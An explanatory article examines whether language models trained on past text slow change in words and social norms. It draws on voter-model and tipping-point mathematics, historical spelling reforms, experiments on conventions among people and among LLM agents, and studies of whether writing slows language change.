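# Do language models trained on past text slow change in human language and social norms?

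## What it would mean for language models to slow change

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in a very large body of existing writing. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them mainly for writing tasks such as drafting e-mails, correcting essays and rewording messages. Each model learns from text gathered up to a certain date, its knowledge cutoff, and learns nothing from later text until its developer trains a new version. Meanwhile, people's language and ideas of how to behave keep changing. Linguists and AI researchers have therefore asked whether models trained on past text slow the spread of new words, usages and social norms, now that many people read and copy what the models produce.

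A language model could slow change in language by replacing a new word with older phrasing. "Tokenmaxxing", for example, means using as much AI at work as possible (*Dictionary.com's 2026 Word of the Year Is…*, 2026). The word-tracking site EarlyTerms (2026) dates its public emergence to about 20 March 2026, when a New York Times article on technology workers brought it to a mass readership. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 has training data up to January 2026. The company's specification page, *Claude Fable 5*, lists the model's release date as 9 June 2026 and its earliest retirement date as 9 June 2027. Suppose a manager writes in July, "The team has been tokenmaxxing since April and the bill has tripled", and asks Fable 5 to polish the message. The model may keep the word, or it may replace it with "making extensive use of AI tools". If it replaces the word, the manager's colleagues see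 a phrase that anyone could have written in 2023, and the new word loses a chance to spread.

The evidence on which outcome is more likely is indirect. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, gave four freely downloadable models almost exactly this request: "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." The models changed between 10% and 36% of the words. Llama-3.1-8B, which edited most heavily, deleted profanity from 82% of the messages that contained it. It also rewrote "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to say that another incident was only a matter of time. These are small models, and Chen and Chen did not test new words. But Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that commercial models also removed colloquialisms from student essays, and most slang is colloquial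 when it is new.

A word can survive even if it is missing from a model's training data, though. In *KoAGE* (2026), a test of models on new Korean words, proprietary models could define only 11.1% of words from after their training cutoff, against 34.7% of words from before it. Giving the models one example sentence raised those scores by about 20 percentage points. When the models only had to choose the word that fit a gap in a sentence, they were right for 83.3% of the post-cutoff words. "Tokenmaxxing" is also easy to interpret, because "looksmaxxing" dates back to at least 2015 and a model from January 2026 was trained on plenty of examples of the pattern. Whether the manager's word survives probably depends more on whether the model's training favours a more formal substitute than on whether the model can interpret the word.

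### How languages and norms change

Linguists track change through variants, which the *Utterance Selection Model of Language Change* defines as "different ways of saying the same thing", such as "centre" and "center" or "sofa" and "couch". *Hierarchy of Scales in Language Dynamics* (2015) follows the linguist William Croft in splitting change into separate processes. Speakers replicate what they have heard, and occasionally they innovate, usually by slightly altering an existing form. Selection happens when speakers prefer to copy one variant over another, either because the variant itself has some advantage or because certain people who use it have more influence on others.

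The share of people using a successful new variant typically follows an S-shaped curve over time. Uriel Weinreich and colleagues wrote in 1968 that a change runs "from minority to majority to totality", a line quoted in *A Probabilistic Approach in Historical Linguistics Word Order Change in Infinitival Clauses* (2020). A simple model in *Extracting information from S-curves of language change* (2014) gives the reason for the shape. Let ρ be the share of people who have switched. Those who have not yet switched do so at a rate with two parts: a constant *a*, for influences from outside the group such as a spelling reform, and a term *b*ρ, for imitation, which grows as more people switch. Hence

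dρ/dt = (*a* + *b*ρ)(1 − ρ).

With *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.5 per year, the new variant gains about 2 percentage points a year when 2% of people use it, 13 points at 50%, and about 2 points at 95%, when few people are left to adopt it. In this model, the rate of change, meaning how fast new variants replace old ones, depends mostly on *b*.

One word replaces another partly because older speakers die and younger ones grow up with different habits. Canadians once called a couch a "chesterfield". *Symmetry and Universality in Language Change* (2015) reconstructs the word's decline from a survey of people of different ages, using each age group's answers as evidence of how people spoke when its members learned to talk. Among the oldest respondents, "sofa" looked most likely to replace "chesterfield", but "couch" did, so early frequency is a poor guide to which word will take over.

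However, adults continue to adapt their language as they age. Kamath (2025) analysed more than 100 words whose meanings shifted across 7.9 million speeches in the US Congress. Older members usually took longer than younger ones to follow a change, but for most words the effect of age was small. The researchers cautioned, according to McGill University, where the work was done, that politicians are not a representative group of speakers. If the result holds more widely, older speakers differ from older models because they keep adjusting to the speech of people around them, whereas a model's weights stay the same after release.

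Many of these regularities are conventions, ways of speaking or acting that people follow because they expect others to follow them. For example, "couch" works as a word because listeners expect it. A social norm is a shared rule about how people ought to behave, backed by approval and disapproval. Saying "chesterfield" in Toronto today may puzzle a listener for a moment, but swearing in a letter to a client invites a reprimand. Writing often involves both conventions and norms, because forms of address, swearing and the accepted names for groups of people are word choices that others judge. An assistant that removes profanity from four messages in five is therefore applying a norm as well as editing style. Norms also shift as people see what others do and tolerate. A more drastic version of the worry about norms is value lock-in, the lasting entrenchment of one period's or one group's values.

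### How a snapshot model is made and used

A "snapshot model" here means a language model whose weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) stay fixed after training, so that it reflects text up to a certain date.

Developers first collect text from websites, books, forums and transcripts. This text is dated, and it also underrepresents conversation. Schneier on Security's *The Language of AI Could Change How Humans Speak* (2026) points out that training text is mostly written or scripted, with very little of the unscripted conversation that makes up the vast majority of speech. A usage found only in conversation may be years old before it appears often in the collected text.

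In pre-training, a computer repeatedly predicts the next piece of a sentence in this text and adjusts the model's weights to make the actual continuation more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text in almost any style. In post-training, developers narrow this range by training the model further, often on human ratings of its answers, until it behaves like a helpful assistant. This also changes its style and its stated values. The effect can be strong. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott, in *Language models and language change* (2025), retells an anecdote from OpenAI in which researchers accidentally trained a model too hard to produce positive sentiment, after which its stories ended in wedding parties whatever the prompt. The language of a finished assistant is therefore a selection from what people wrote before the cutoff, weighted by the preferences of raters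 and developers, rather than an average of it. As a result, a model can pull people towards forms that were never common in the past.

A language model's weights don't change after release. Users can put new words into a request, and the model can work with them during that exchange, but the words don't carry over to the next user. Customers get a more up-to-date model when the developer trains a successor and they switch to it. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff for its four current models, so a manager who has switched to one of them is using a model whose training data covers the spring when "tokenmaxxing" took off. How far the models people use lag behind current usage has to be measured.

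Han (2026), in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*, places language models within an older account of language change, in which each person hears only a small, local part of a language and builds a personal way of speaking from it. A model aggregates the writing of a whole population, transforms it in training, and produces samples of the result for users who are otherwise unconnected. Han calls such a model a "distributional mediator". It changes how often people encounter each competing variant, but they still decide which ones to use. An update to the model can also change those frequencies for all its users at once, which rarely happens when people learn from one another.

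A very large number of people are exposed to language models. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* of 29 September 2026. On 28 October, Alphabet announced that Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, according to the trade publication PPC Land. The two figures cover different periods and probably include many of the same people, so their sum means little. Abdulhai and colleagues report that writing is the most common use.

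### Trott's hypotheses

Trott set out the possibilities before ChatGPT existed, in August 2021, in *Could language models change language?*, a set of notes that he labelled speculative. His starting point was predictive text in e-mail: if the suggested word is close enough to the intended one, people may accept it, and the software has shaped the sentence a little. He compared this with the disputed claim that writing slows the change of spoken language, and listed four hypotheses:

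- Models slow or freeze language change across the board. This would need models to pervade society.
- Models freeze language selectively, in proportion to their use, so that heavily mediated registers (the varieties of language suited to particular settings, such as formal letters) stand still while others move on.
- Models keep up. Developers retrain them on new text, and they trail human usage slightly without obstructing it.
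- Models innovate, combining elements into expressions that people then adopt.

Trott thought the selective freeze was the most likely outcome, and it remains the most useful of the four because researchers can test it. Many societies already have a literary variety that changes slowly beside informal ones that change fast. Use of models also varies by setting. Chen and Chen cite estimates that by late 2024, signs of model assistance appeared in about 18% of consumer complaints to a US financial regulator, 24% of corporate press releases, and 38% of posts on question-answering and blogging platforms, but in under 3% of posts on Reddit. If models slow change where they are used, new words should be spreading more slowly in press releases than on Reddit, and the gap should be wider than it was before 2022. The earlier comparison is needed because press releases were already more formal than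 Reddit posts.

The last hypothesis has gained support since 2021. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) argues that earlier language technology helped people write, whereas current models drive change by producing language themselves. A model that uses a rare word very often can make the word common.

Trott's 2025 essay reframed the question as which of two outcomes is more likely. Under homogenisation, everyone's usage converges on the language of a few shared models. Under the "nova" hypothesis, which he named after the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea about religious choice, models adapt to their users and language splits into many small personal idioms. He expects homogenisation, because most people use one of a handful of models and few try to get unusual language from them. In a footnote he adds an outcome he had overlooked, that people might deliberately avoid language that looks machine-made.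 *Machine Speech, Human Speech* (Mezeklieva, 2026), an Amsterdam master's thesis, explores that possibility. Han also expects that a form that spreads through models may come to sound "AI-like" and then fall out of favour.

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) describes several of these scenarios mathematically. Each writer has a preferred style *r* and feels some pressure λ, between 0 and 1, to conform to the language model's style *q*. If the model is fixed, the writer's usage settles at (1 − λ)*r* + λ*q*. For example, one writer might prefer to use a new spelling 90% of the time and another 10%. If the model uses it 20% of the time and λ is one half, the writers settle at 55% and 15%. The gap between them shrinks from 80 points to 40, and their average drops from 50% to 35%.

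If the developer then keeps retraining the model on what the two writers produce, the equations lead to 70% and 30%. This removes the bias towards the old spelling, since the average is back at 50%. But the gap is still 40 points, so retraining restores none of the lost variety. In Thejaswi and colleagues' analysis, variety can survive when each model learns from its own user in particular, or when writers hold to their own preferences (when λ is small).

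The writers' preferences in this framework never change, so it does not directly address the speed of change. To address it, we can extend the arithmetic slightly and suppose that both writers come to prefer the new spelling every time. With the fixed model, their use of the new spelling stops rising at 60%, so the change never completes. With the retrained model, it reaches 100%, but later than it would have without the model. Trott's first and third hypotheses thus differ mainly in whether newer models replace the old one and whether their training text records what people have come to prefer.

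Trott names three preconditions for models to change language at all. People must use them widely in some domain, their output must differ from what people would have written anyway, and users must adopt those differences in their own later language. The number of people using models is strong evidence that the first is met. On the second, Trott describes an experiment in which nine people judged whether articles were written by humans or machines. The five who often used models for writing were right 92.7% of the time on average, while the other four did little better than chance, at 56.7%. So the output did differ, though only the frequent users could reliably tell. The third precondition is the least certain. Psychologists have long known that people reuse words and sentence structures they have just encountered, an effect called priming, but Trott notes that most of the evidence comes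 from laboratories and that how long the effect lasts is an open question. He suggests that its duration might not matter if people use models daily, since they would be primed again each day.

Even if all three hold, they show that models have an influence, but not in which direction. To slow change, a model's output must be older than current human usage. Output that instead favours a previously rare word redirects language and speeds up that word's spread.

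### Four meanings of "slowing"

Claims that models slow language change conflate at least four effects, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

**Fewer innovations.** People might coin fewer new words and phrases because ready-made wording is always available. There is no sign that they have stopped. Dictionary.com's account of 2026 describes new "-maxxing" words appearing all year. According to Oxford University Press' *Oxford Word of the Year 2026* (2026), the relative frequency of its choice for the year, "slopaganda", rose 1300% over 2025. Three academics had introduced the word's modern sense, propaganda made with generative AI, only at the end of 2025. But dictionaries pick such words for their conspicuous growth, so these examples can't show whether the total number of coinages has fallen.

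**Slower spread.** New variants may arise as often as ever but take longer to catch on because people encounter them less. In the S-curve model, this means a smaller *b*. Suppose that models edit a third of all text and remove a new variant from half of what they edit. Readers then encounter it one-sixth less often. If *b* also drops by a sixth, from 0.5 to about 0.42, the variant takes 15.7 years to reach 95% of people instead of 13.5. A delay of about two years would be hard to detect in the few years since ChatGPT's release. The effect would be smaller still because people also encounter new variants in conversation, where most models play no part.

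**Longer survival of old variants.** An assistant that keeps supplying a form that people have mostly dropped could lengthen the last part of the curve. For example, "chesterfield" would keep appearing in furniture advertisements long after Canadians had stopped saying it. The new form may still have spread at full speed. Where the old form survives beside the new one, this kind of slowing *increases* variety in the language.

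**Less variety**, or homogenisation, means that the differences between people's usage shrink. Most studies measure this effect, and it is the one people most often mistake for slowing. Trott's definition of the homogenisation hypothesis includes both, with models collapsing variance and preventing further change. But one can happen without the other, as an imaginary office of 100 people illustrates. At first, 40 people end their e-mails with "Regards", 30 with "Best" and 30 with "Cheers". Then everyone gets an assistant that tends to close with "Warmly". Variety here is the chance that two e-mails picked at random end differently, assuming everyone sends the same number.

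| | Regards | Best | Cheers | Warmly | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0.66 |
| After one year | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.75 |
| After two years | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0.18 |

Ninety people have changed their habit in two years, which is very fast for a convention, and the office has become far more uniform. The middle row illustrates Han's point that a form favoured by models can spread without any loss of variety. A researcher who measured after one year would report that the assistant had made the office's language more diverse. In an office without an assistant, the original closings might stay in the same proportions for a decade, with high variety and no change.

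Less variety could still slow change. On the account of language change that Trott adopts, new norms of usage develop from small differences between speakers, much as evolution works on mutations. If nine people in ten write alike, there are fewer alternatives for others to pick up, and later changes may have less to start from. How much this matters depends on where innovations come from. Uniform office e-mail would not have prevented "looksmaxxing", for example, which began among a small group of mostly young men on internet forums.

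## Mathematical models of speakers who never change

A snapshot model contributes to a great deal of writing, but its usage stays roughly where it was at the cutoff. Long before chat assistants existed, physicists and mathematicians studied populations with members like this, whom they usually call zealots. "Committed speaker" is a better term for language, meaning someone who influences other people's usage but never changes variant. With the equations from this work, we can ask whether committed speakers can stop a new variant from taking over and, if not, how long they can delay it. The equations apply to norms as well as words. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026) note in *Opinion dynamics* that researchers often model social norms and values in the same way as opinions.

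### Random copying

In the voter model, each person uses one of two variants, and neither variant has an advantage. At each step, a randomly chosen person copies the variant of another randomly chosen person. If 30 people in 100 say "couch" and 70 say "sofa", the number of "couch" speakers is as likely to fall as to rise at the next step, so their share stays at 30% on average. By chance, everyone eventually uses the same word, and the probability that this word is "couch" is 30%.

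Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, studied a model in which some people never copy others. Suppose one person in 100 is committed to "sofa" and nobody to "couch". In a large population, the share of people who say "couch" then shrinks on average by about 1% per round, where a round is long enough for each person to have one chance to copy. That share halves every 69 rounds until the word is gone, however popular it was at the start.

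If both words have committed speakers, neither disappears. When a share *z*₊ of the population is committed to the new word and a share *z*₋ to the old one, the new word's average share settles at *z*₊/(*z*₊ + *z*₋). With three people committed to "couch" for every one committed to "sofa", "couch" settles at 75%, whether the committed speakers make up 40% of the population or 0.4%. Their total number affects only how fast the average settles, because the distance to the final value shrinks at the rate *z*₊ + *z*₋.

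Random fluctuations around that value depend on the number of committed speakers and hardly at all on population size. By Mobilia and colleagues' formula, 50 committed speakers on each side would keep the split between about 40% and 60% nearly all the time, even in a population of a million. But the population would approach an even split very slowly, with the distance shrinking by a factor of 2.7 every 10,000 rounds, or 27 years if a round lasts a day. So in this model, a small committed group can determine the eventual split but have almost no visible effect over the lifetime of one language model.

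Committed speakers can also preserve variety. In *The role of zealots in the spread of linguistic traits*, Dornelas, Anteneodo and colleagues (2025) gave each simulated person two changeable features with two possible values each. Committed speakers used only two of the four possible combinations, but when both kinds were present, the population kept all four. For example, if one group always writes "colour" and "organise" and another always writes "color" and "organize", some people will write "colour" and "organize", a combination neither group uses. By this logic, two competing assistants with different fixed styles could sustain more variety than a single one, while also keeping old forms in use.

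Though simple, the voter model has had some success with real people. *Voter model can accurately predict individual opinions in online populations* (2025) applied it to a Twitter dataset from the 2017 French presidential election, treating political parties as the zealots, and compared the opinions the model assigned to other users with their known opinions. The match concerns the long-run average, so it does not show that the model gets the speed of change right, which matters most here.

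One doubtful assumption of the ordinary voter model is that a group's influence is proportional to its share of the population, *x*. *Breaking co-existence* (Kitching, Ramirez and colleagues, 2025) instead makes influence proportional to *x* to the power *q*, so the ordinary model is the case *q* = 1. If *q* is below 1, small groups have more than proportional influence, and no number of speakers committed to the old variant can eliminate the new one. If *q* is above 1, small groups have less than proportional influence, and a sufficiently rare variant dies out even if nobody is committed to the other one. With *q* = 2, the equation implies that speakers committed to one variant can win over everybody else once they exceed about 17% of the population, however many people start with the other variant.

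The evidence on the exponent *q* is mixed. Kitching and colleagues cite values of 0.24 and 0.46 from psychological experiments, and 1.31 from studies of the dynamics of languages. A word used by 1% of people would have an influence of 12% if *q* were 0.46, but only 0.24% if it were 1.31. The value of 1.31 comes from work on whole languages and may not apply to single words. But the difference is large enough to determine whether a new word needs committed speakers to protect it.

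### Two centuries of changes in books

Amato, Lacasa and colleagues (2018), in *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language*, fitted a related equation to real changes. They followed 2,541 of them in English and Spanish books published between 1800 and 2008, using the word counts that Google compiled from about five million scanned volumes. The changes fall into three classes:

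- **Formal institution.** The Royal Spanish Academy changed the spelling of 23 words in reforms of 1815, 1884, 1911 and 1954. For example, "quando" ("when") became "cuando".
- **Informal institution.** American dictionaries, beginning with Noah Webster's of 1828, promoted new spellings of 900 words, such as "center" for "centre".
- **Unregulated change.** No authority favoured either side in the remaining 1,618 cases. Most concern the Spanish past subjunctive, which has two equivalent endings, -ra and -se, and the researchers tracked it in 1,571 verbs. They also followed 46 American words and expressions that replaced British ones in the United States, such as "garbage" for "rubbish", and the spelling of the Spanish adverb "sólo" ("only") with or without an accent.

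Let *n*(*t*) be the new form's share in year *t*. A fraction *c* of authors are committed to the old form. Among the others, a fraction γ follow the institution and write the new form, while the rest pick a form in proportion to its current frequency, as in the voter model. The next year's share is therefore

*n*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *c*)(1 − γ)*n*(*t*) + (1 − *c*)γ.

The first term represents authors who copy the new form from current usage, and the second represents those who follow the institution. For the academy's reforms, the best fit was γ = 0.2 and *c* = 0.006. The new spellings already had an average share of 42% in the year of the reform, and with these values the equation gives 80% after five years and 92% after ten. For the American dictionaries, γ was only 0.02, with *c* = 0.003, and a spelling that starts at 50% reaches about 58% in ten years. In the unregulated cases, γ was between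 0.003 and practically zero.

So authority was associated with faster change. The gap between the new form's share and its final share halved every three years under the academy and every 30 years with the dictionaries. These data are observational, and part of the difference may arise because academies approve spellings that writers are already adopting, as the starting share of 42% suggests. But the switch came abruptly after each reform, and it took about the same time in 1815 as in 1954, although the later Spanish data contain almost 60 times as many words. This pattern is hard to explain if the academy merely followed its writers.

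Speakers who never change their usage can also drive a change. Amato and colleagues used authors committed to the *new* form to explain the unregulated changes, which needed another driving force. Spanish writers who prefer -se sometimes use -ra as well, whereas those who prefer -ra seldom use -se. The researchers could reproduce the rise of -ra, from about 20% of uses in the early nineteenth century to about 80% two centuries later, by assuming that 0.5% of authors were committed to it. With that share, the gap to full adoption takes about 140 years to halve.

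In the academy's case, the old spellings never quite disappeared. The supplement to the paper traces most of the remainder to historical compendia and new editions of old books. "Quando" appears, for instance, in a volume on liturgical manuscripts published in 1977. A reprint is the closest thing in these data to a snapshot model, because it puts old usage in front of new readers. Reprints and similar books made up a very small part of what was published, and a language model could contribute far more. The equation gives the highest share that the new form can reach for any number of authors committed to the old one:

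| Authors committed to the old form | Ceiling with an academy (γ = 0.2) | Ceiling with dictionaries (γ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 97% | 77% |
| 5% | 79% | 28% |
| 20% | 44% | 7% |

The first row matches the real reforms in the academy's column; the others are extrapolations. The rows show that the ceiling is roughly γ/(γ + *c*), so it depends on how *c* compares with γ. A level of 20% is conceivable as a share of text, given the estimates for press releases cited earlier. But press releases written with an assistant would count towards *c* only if the assistant always restored the old form. There is no reason to expect that for spellings like "center", which were well established before any cutoff. A language model could also have the same effect as the institution if a developer trained it to prefer a new form, because its output would then add to γ and speed up the change.

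These results have other limits. Amato and colleagues included only changes that took place, so the fits can't show how often committed authors prevented a change. In Google's data, an obscure book counts as much as a bestseller. Individual words also differ more than the averages suggest. In American books, "behavior" overtook "behaviour" almost a century before the plural "behaviors" overtook "behaviours".

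### A frozen language model and a regularly replaced one

In Amato and colleagues' equation, the new form spreads because an institution or a committed group pushes it, but many new words have an advantage of their own. None of the papers above combines such an advantage with a language model that gets replaced. The illustration below combines the two, but its numbers are invented and not fitted to data.

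Let *x* be the new variant's share in the population. Its advantage is *s* per year, so that on its own it would grow by a fraction *s* annually while rare. People also copy a language model that never uses the variant, and this makes its users return to the old form at a yearly rate *m*. Then

d*x*/d*t* = *sx*(1 − *x*) − *mx*.

When the variant is rare, its share grows at a rate of *s* − *m*, so it spreads only if *s* is greater than *m*. Its share then levels off at 1 − *m*/*s*. With *s* = 0.10 and *m* = 0.02, the share levels off at 80%, and growing from 1% to 50% takes about 61 years, compared with 46 when *m* = 0. With *m* = 0.05, the share never exceeds 50%.

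The effect is much smaller for fast changes. If *s* is 0.5, as it might be for a successful slang word, the same pull of 0.02 means that the rise from 1% to 50% takes 9.7 years instead of 9.2, and the ceiling is 96%. A permanently frozen model would therefore hinder slow, barely noticed changes, such as the drift from -se to -ra, more than the spread of a word like "tokenmaxxing".

If each person reconsiders their choice of word once a year and copies something they have recently heard or read, *m* is roughly the share of that material that comes from the language model. At *m* = 0.02, the model produces one fiftieth of it. For random copying, the arithmetic is the same whether a language model is an extra speaker or, in Han's term, a mediator. If assistants remove the new variant from a fraction *k* of the text people copy from, people drop the variant at a net rate *kx*, the same rate as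 if a fraction *k* of that text came from speakers committed to the old form.

Whether a frozen model blocks a change or only delays it depends on whether people ever return to the old form. Suppose, as before, that models edit a third of all text and remove the new variant from half of what they edit. If people learned only from text and reconsidered their choice of variant once a year, *m* would be about 0.17, and a frozen model would block any variant with an advantage of 0.10. The same editing caused only a delay in the earlier S-curve equation, because nobody in that equation returns to the old form. People can easily go back when the old form is a synonym, as "sofa" is for "couch", but less easily when the new word names something that had no name.

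In practice, developers replace their models. Suppose that the language model uses the variant as often as people did τ years ago. The pull then depends on the difference between past and present usage:

d*x*/d*t* = *sx*(1 − *x*) + *m*[*x*(*t* − τ) − *x*(*t*)].

While the variant is rare, it grows at a constant rate λ, which solves

λ = *s* − *m*(1 − e^(−λτ)).

For short lags, λ is close to *s*/(1 + *m*τ). This is positive whenever *s* is, so a regularly replaced model can slow a change but not stop it. When usage settles, past and present usage are equal, the pull is zero, and the variant reaches 100%. The table compares the cases for *s* = 0.10 and a lag of 1.5 years.

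| Language model | *m* | Early growth per year (λ) | Final share | Years from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.100 | 100% | 46 |
| Frozen for good | 0.02 | 0.080 | 80% | 61 |
| Replaced, 1.5 years behind | 0.02 | 0.097 | 100% | 47 |
| Frozen for good | 0.5 | below zero | 0% | never |
| Replaced, 1.5 years behind | 0.5 | 0.058 | 100% | 79 |

With weak influence (*m* = 0.02), replacing the model removes nearly all of the delay. With very strong influence, where half of what people copy comes from a machine, a frozen model blocks the change, but if the model is replaced, the change proceeds at a little over half speed.

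These figures assume that the language model exactly copies human usage at the cutoff, which post-training makes doubtful. If each new version uses the variant 10% less often than people did at its cutoff, perhaps because raters prefer more formal wording, then with *m* = 0.5, early growth falls from 0.058 to 0.030, and the variant never gets past 50%. A small bias that every version shares works like a frozen model of strength 0.05, and here it has a more lasting effect than the lag. If each version instead uses the variant about 16% more often than people did at its cutoff, this cancels the effect of the lag on early growth, and any stronger preference makes the variant spread faster than it would have without the language model.

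The equations also assume that nobody trains the model on the output of earlier models. If a third of the training text came from the previous version, which was itself out of date, the average lag would grow from 1.5 years to about 2.25. Lastly, the equations assume uniform mixing, in which everybody is equally likely to copy everybody else and uses the language model to the same extent. In practice, people copy their friends and colleagues more than strangers. A word could become established among teenagers who rarely let an assistant edit their messages, and the models might have learned it by the time it reached press releases. Uniform mixing probably exaggerates the delay for such words and may understate it for terms that spread mainly through professional writing.

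### Minorities that tip a convention

In the models discussed so far, a small change in the number of committed speakers mostly has a small effect on the speed of change. But in tipping models, a committed minority has almost no effect until it reaches a critical size, and then the whole population switches to its convention.

Centola, Becker and colleagues tested this on people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018). They recruited 194 participants online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the participants met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon agreed on one name. The experimenters then introduced confederates, who always typed one alternative name.

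In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, on average only 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. The new name won a majority in all five groups with 25% or more. The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group, and in one comparison a single additional confederate was enough for the new name to win. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal threshold. Their participants had no attachment to the old name beyond the money, and the name had existed for only a few minutes.

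It may seem strange that the voter model has no such threshold, since any number of committed speakers wins there if nobody opposes them. Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, trace the difference to memory. In their model, each person remembers the last *M* things they heard and uses whichever variant was more common among them. Let *r* be the share of utterances that contain the new variant, *C* the committed share of the population, and Φ(*r*) the probability that the new variant has the majority in a person's memory. Usage is stable when

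*r* = *C* + (1 − *C*)Φ(*r*).

If speakers remember only one item, Φ(*r*) is *r*. This is the voter model, and the only stable outcome is for everybody to adopt the committed speakers' variant. With a longer memory, a rare variant rarely gets a majority, so Φ(*r*) is much smaller than *r* at first and the old convention can survive. The critical minority given by the formula is 11% for a memory of three items and 31% for 25 items, and it approaches 50% as memory grows.

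The formula can also estimate how a snapshot model would affect a movement for change. If another 5% of speakers are committed to the *old* convention, the critical minority for a memory of three items rises only from 11% to about 12%. The inputs are again invented, but the result suggests that where conventions have a tipping point, ordinary people's memory of past usage does more to preserve the old form than a modest number of frozen speakers does.

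Thresholds also appear where people are penalized for breaking a norm. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) set up small experimental societies in which members' preferences gradually moved away from an existing norm. A threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96% of these societies. When participants could set the penalty for non-conformity themselves, they set it too high and norms that no longer served them persisted, so an old norm can survive even when no one is committed to it.

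A threshold measured in a short experiment may also depend partly on how long the experiment ran. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates committed members who move around a network and so keep meeting new neighbours. In many configurations, the population always switched eventually, but the time it took varied. Movement shortened that time the most, while memory slowed the switch. If real populations behave like this, a minority that seems to have failed may only need more time.

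Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) later repeated the naming experiment with language models as the participants in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. Groups of 24 simulated players, all running on the same language model, chose letters of the alphabet as names. Each prompt listed the player's last five encounters. The groups reached agreement without central instruction, and committed minorities could overturn that agreement. Some names were harder to dislodge than others, even when individual players had shown no preference between them at the start.

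In one case that they examined closely, a language model player whose first choice matched its partner's kept the same name 99.4% of the time, and one whose choice did not match switched 97.3% of the time. So although its weights are fixed, a snapshot model resembles a committed speaker only at the start of each conversation. It therefore slows the spread of new words less when users type them than when it would have to supply them unprompted.

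The size of the critical minority varies widely. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 10% to 40% in theoretical work and 2% to 67% in populations of language models, depending on the model. Ashery and colleagues cite observations of real societies in which minorities as small as 0.3% caused substantial linguistic and social change.

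The position of the committed players in the network explains some of this range. Passaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 players, with behaviour taken from four language models, in networks where a few players had many contacts and most had few. On the most uneven network, the median critical minority was 3% when the committed players had the most contacts, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest contacts. These were artificial players choosing between two words, so the percentages do not transfer to people. The order probably does, since a well-connected speaker reaches more listeners, and a chat assistant with hundreds of millions of users is better connected than any person. A new expression favoured by such an assistant could therefore tip a convention with far less support than one that spreads from an ordinary group of friends.

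## Writing, print and spelling standards

A book, like a snapshot model, stays the same while its readers' language changes. If fixed texts slow language change, centuries of reading and copying them should have done so, but linguists have long disagreed about whether they did. Ferdinand de Saussure, one of the founders of modern linguistics, rejected the idea that languages change faster without writing: "Nothing could be further from the truth." But as the linguist Florian Coulmas points out, Saussure immediately conceded that writing "may retard the process of change under certain conditions".

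It is hard to settle whether writing slows language change because nobody can observe how a written language would have changed without writing. Comparing English with an unwritten language doesn't isolate the effect of writing, since the two also differ in other ways, and the unwritten language usually has no record of how people spoke it 500 years ago.

### Languages with and without writing

In her 1962 article "Literacy as a Factor in Language Change", Marjorie Zengel tried to measure literacy's effect on vocabulary. She expected widespread literacy to make vocabulary more stable. According to Ivonne Calito's summary in Public Anthropology's *American Anthropologist 1962*, Zengel used two word lists, one with 32 items from the Swadesh list (a standard set of basic meanings such as "water" and "hand") and one of legal terms. She then calculated retention rates, the share of words that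 survived from one period to another.

Zengel had set out to test a different claim, but her result supported the idea that vocabulary changes at different speeds in different areas of meaning. She also acknowledged that nobody knows how often people used the legal terms outside the law. Lawyers have good reason to repeat the exact words of an old statute, so a term can survive in legal writing long after everyone else has stopped using it.

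The list of 32 basic words was also too short to reveal a moderate effect. Linguists of the time often assumed that a language keeps about 86% of its basic vocabulary over a thousand years, which would leave 27 or 28 of the words. If literacy halved the rate of loss, about 30 would survive, and a difference of two words often arises by chance. The 86% figure is also not a dependable baseline. *Loanword typology* notes that replacement rates turned out to vary with the meaning of the word and with historical circumstances. William Elmendorf, another contributor to the 1962 volume that Public Anthropology summarises, argued that languages whose speakers avoid certain words as taboo had replaced basic vocabulary faster than other languages.

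Meloni, Cathcart and colleagues (2025), in *Writing does not impact the evolutionary dynamics of syntax*, compared many languages at once. They examined 763 constructions for combining clauses in 59 languages. In "When driving, you look ahead", for example, "driving" has no subject or tense of its own and depends on the main clause, whereas "You drive, you look ahead" puts two equal clauses side by side. The researchers scored how unequal the clauses were and used the family trees of the languages to model how this score, *X*, changed over time:

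d*X* = α(θ − *X*)d*t* + σd*W*.

Here θ is the value towards which languages tend, α is the strength of that tendency, and σ is the size of the random changes (d*W* is random noise). Meloni and colleagues estimated these numbers separately for tree branches with writing and branches without it. If writing slows this kind of change, the branches with writing should have a smaller σ, or a larger α, which would keep languages closer to θ.

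There was no significant difference between languages with and without writing. Within the Indo-European family, α was probably larger with writing (95% probability) and σ probably smaller (80%), which may mean that written norms held syntax in place there. Averaged over the families, though, the plausible range for the difference in σ runs from well below zero to well above it, so the data fit either a substantial slowing or a speeding-up. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its result.

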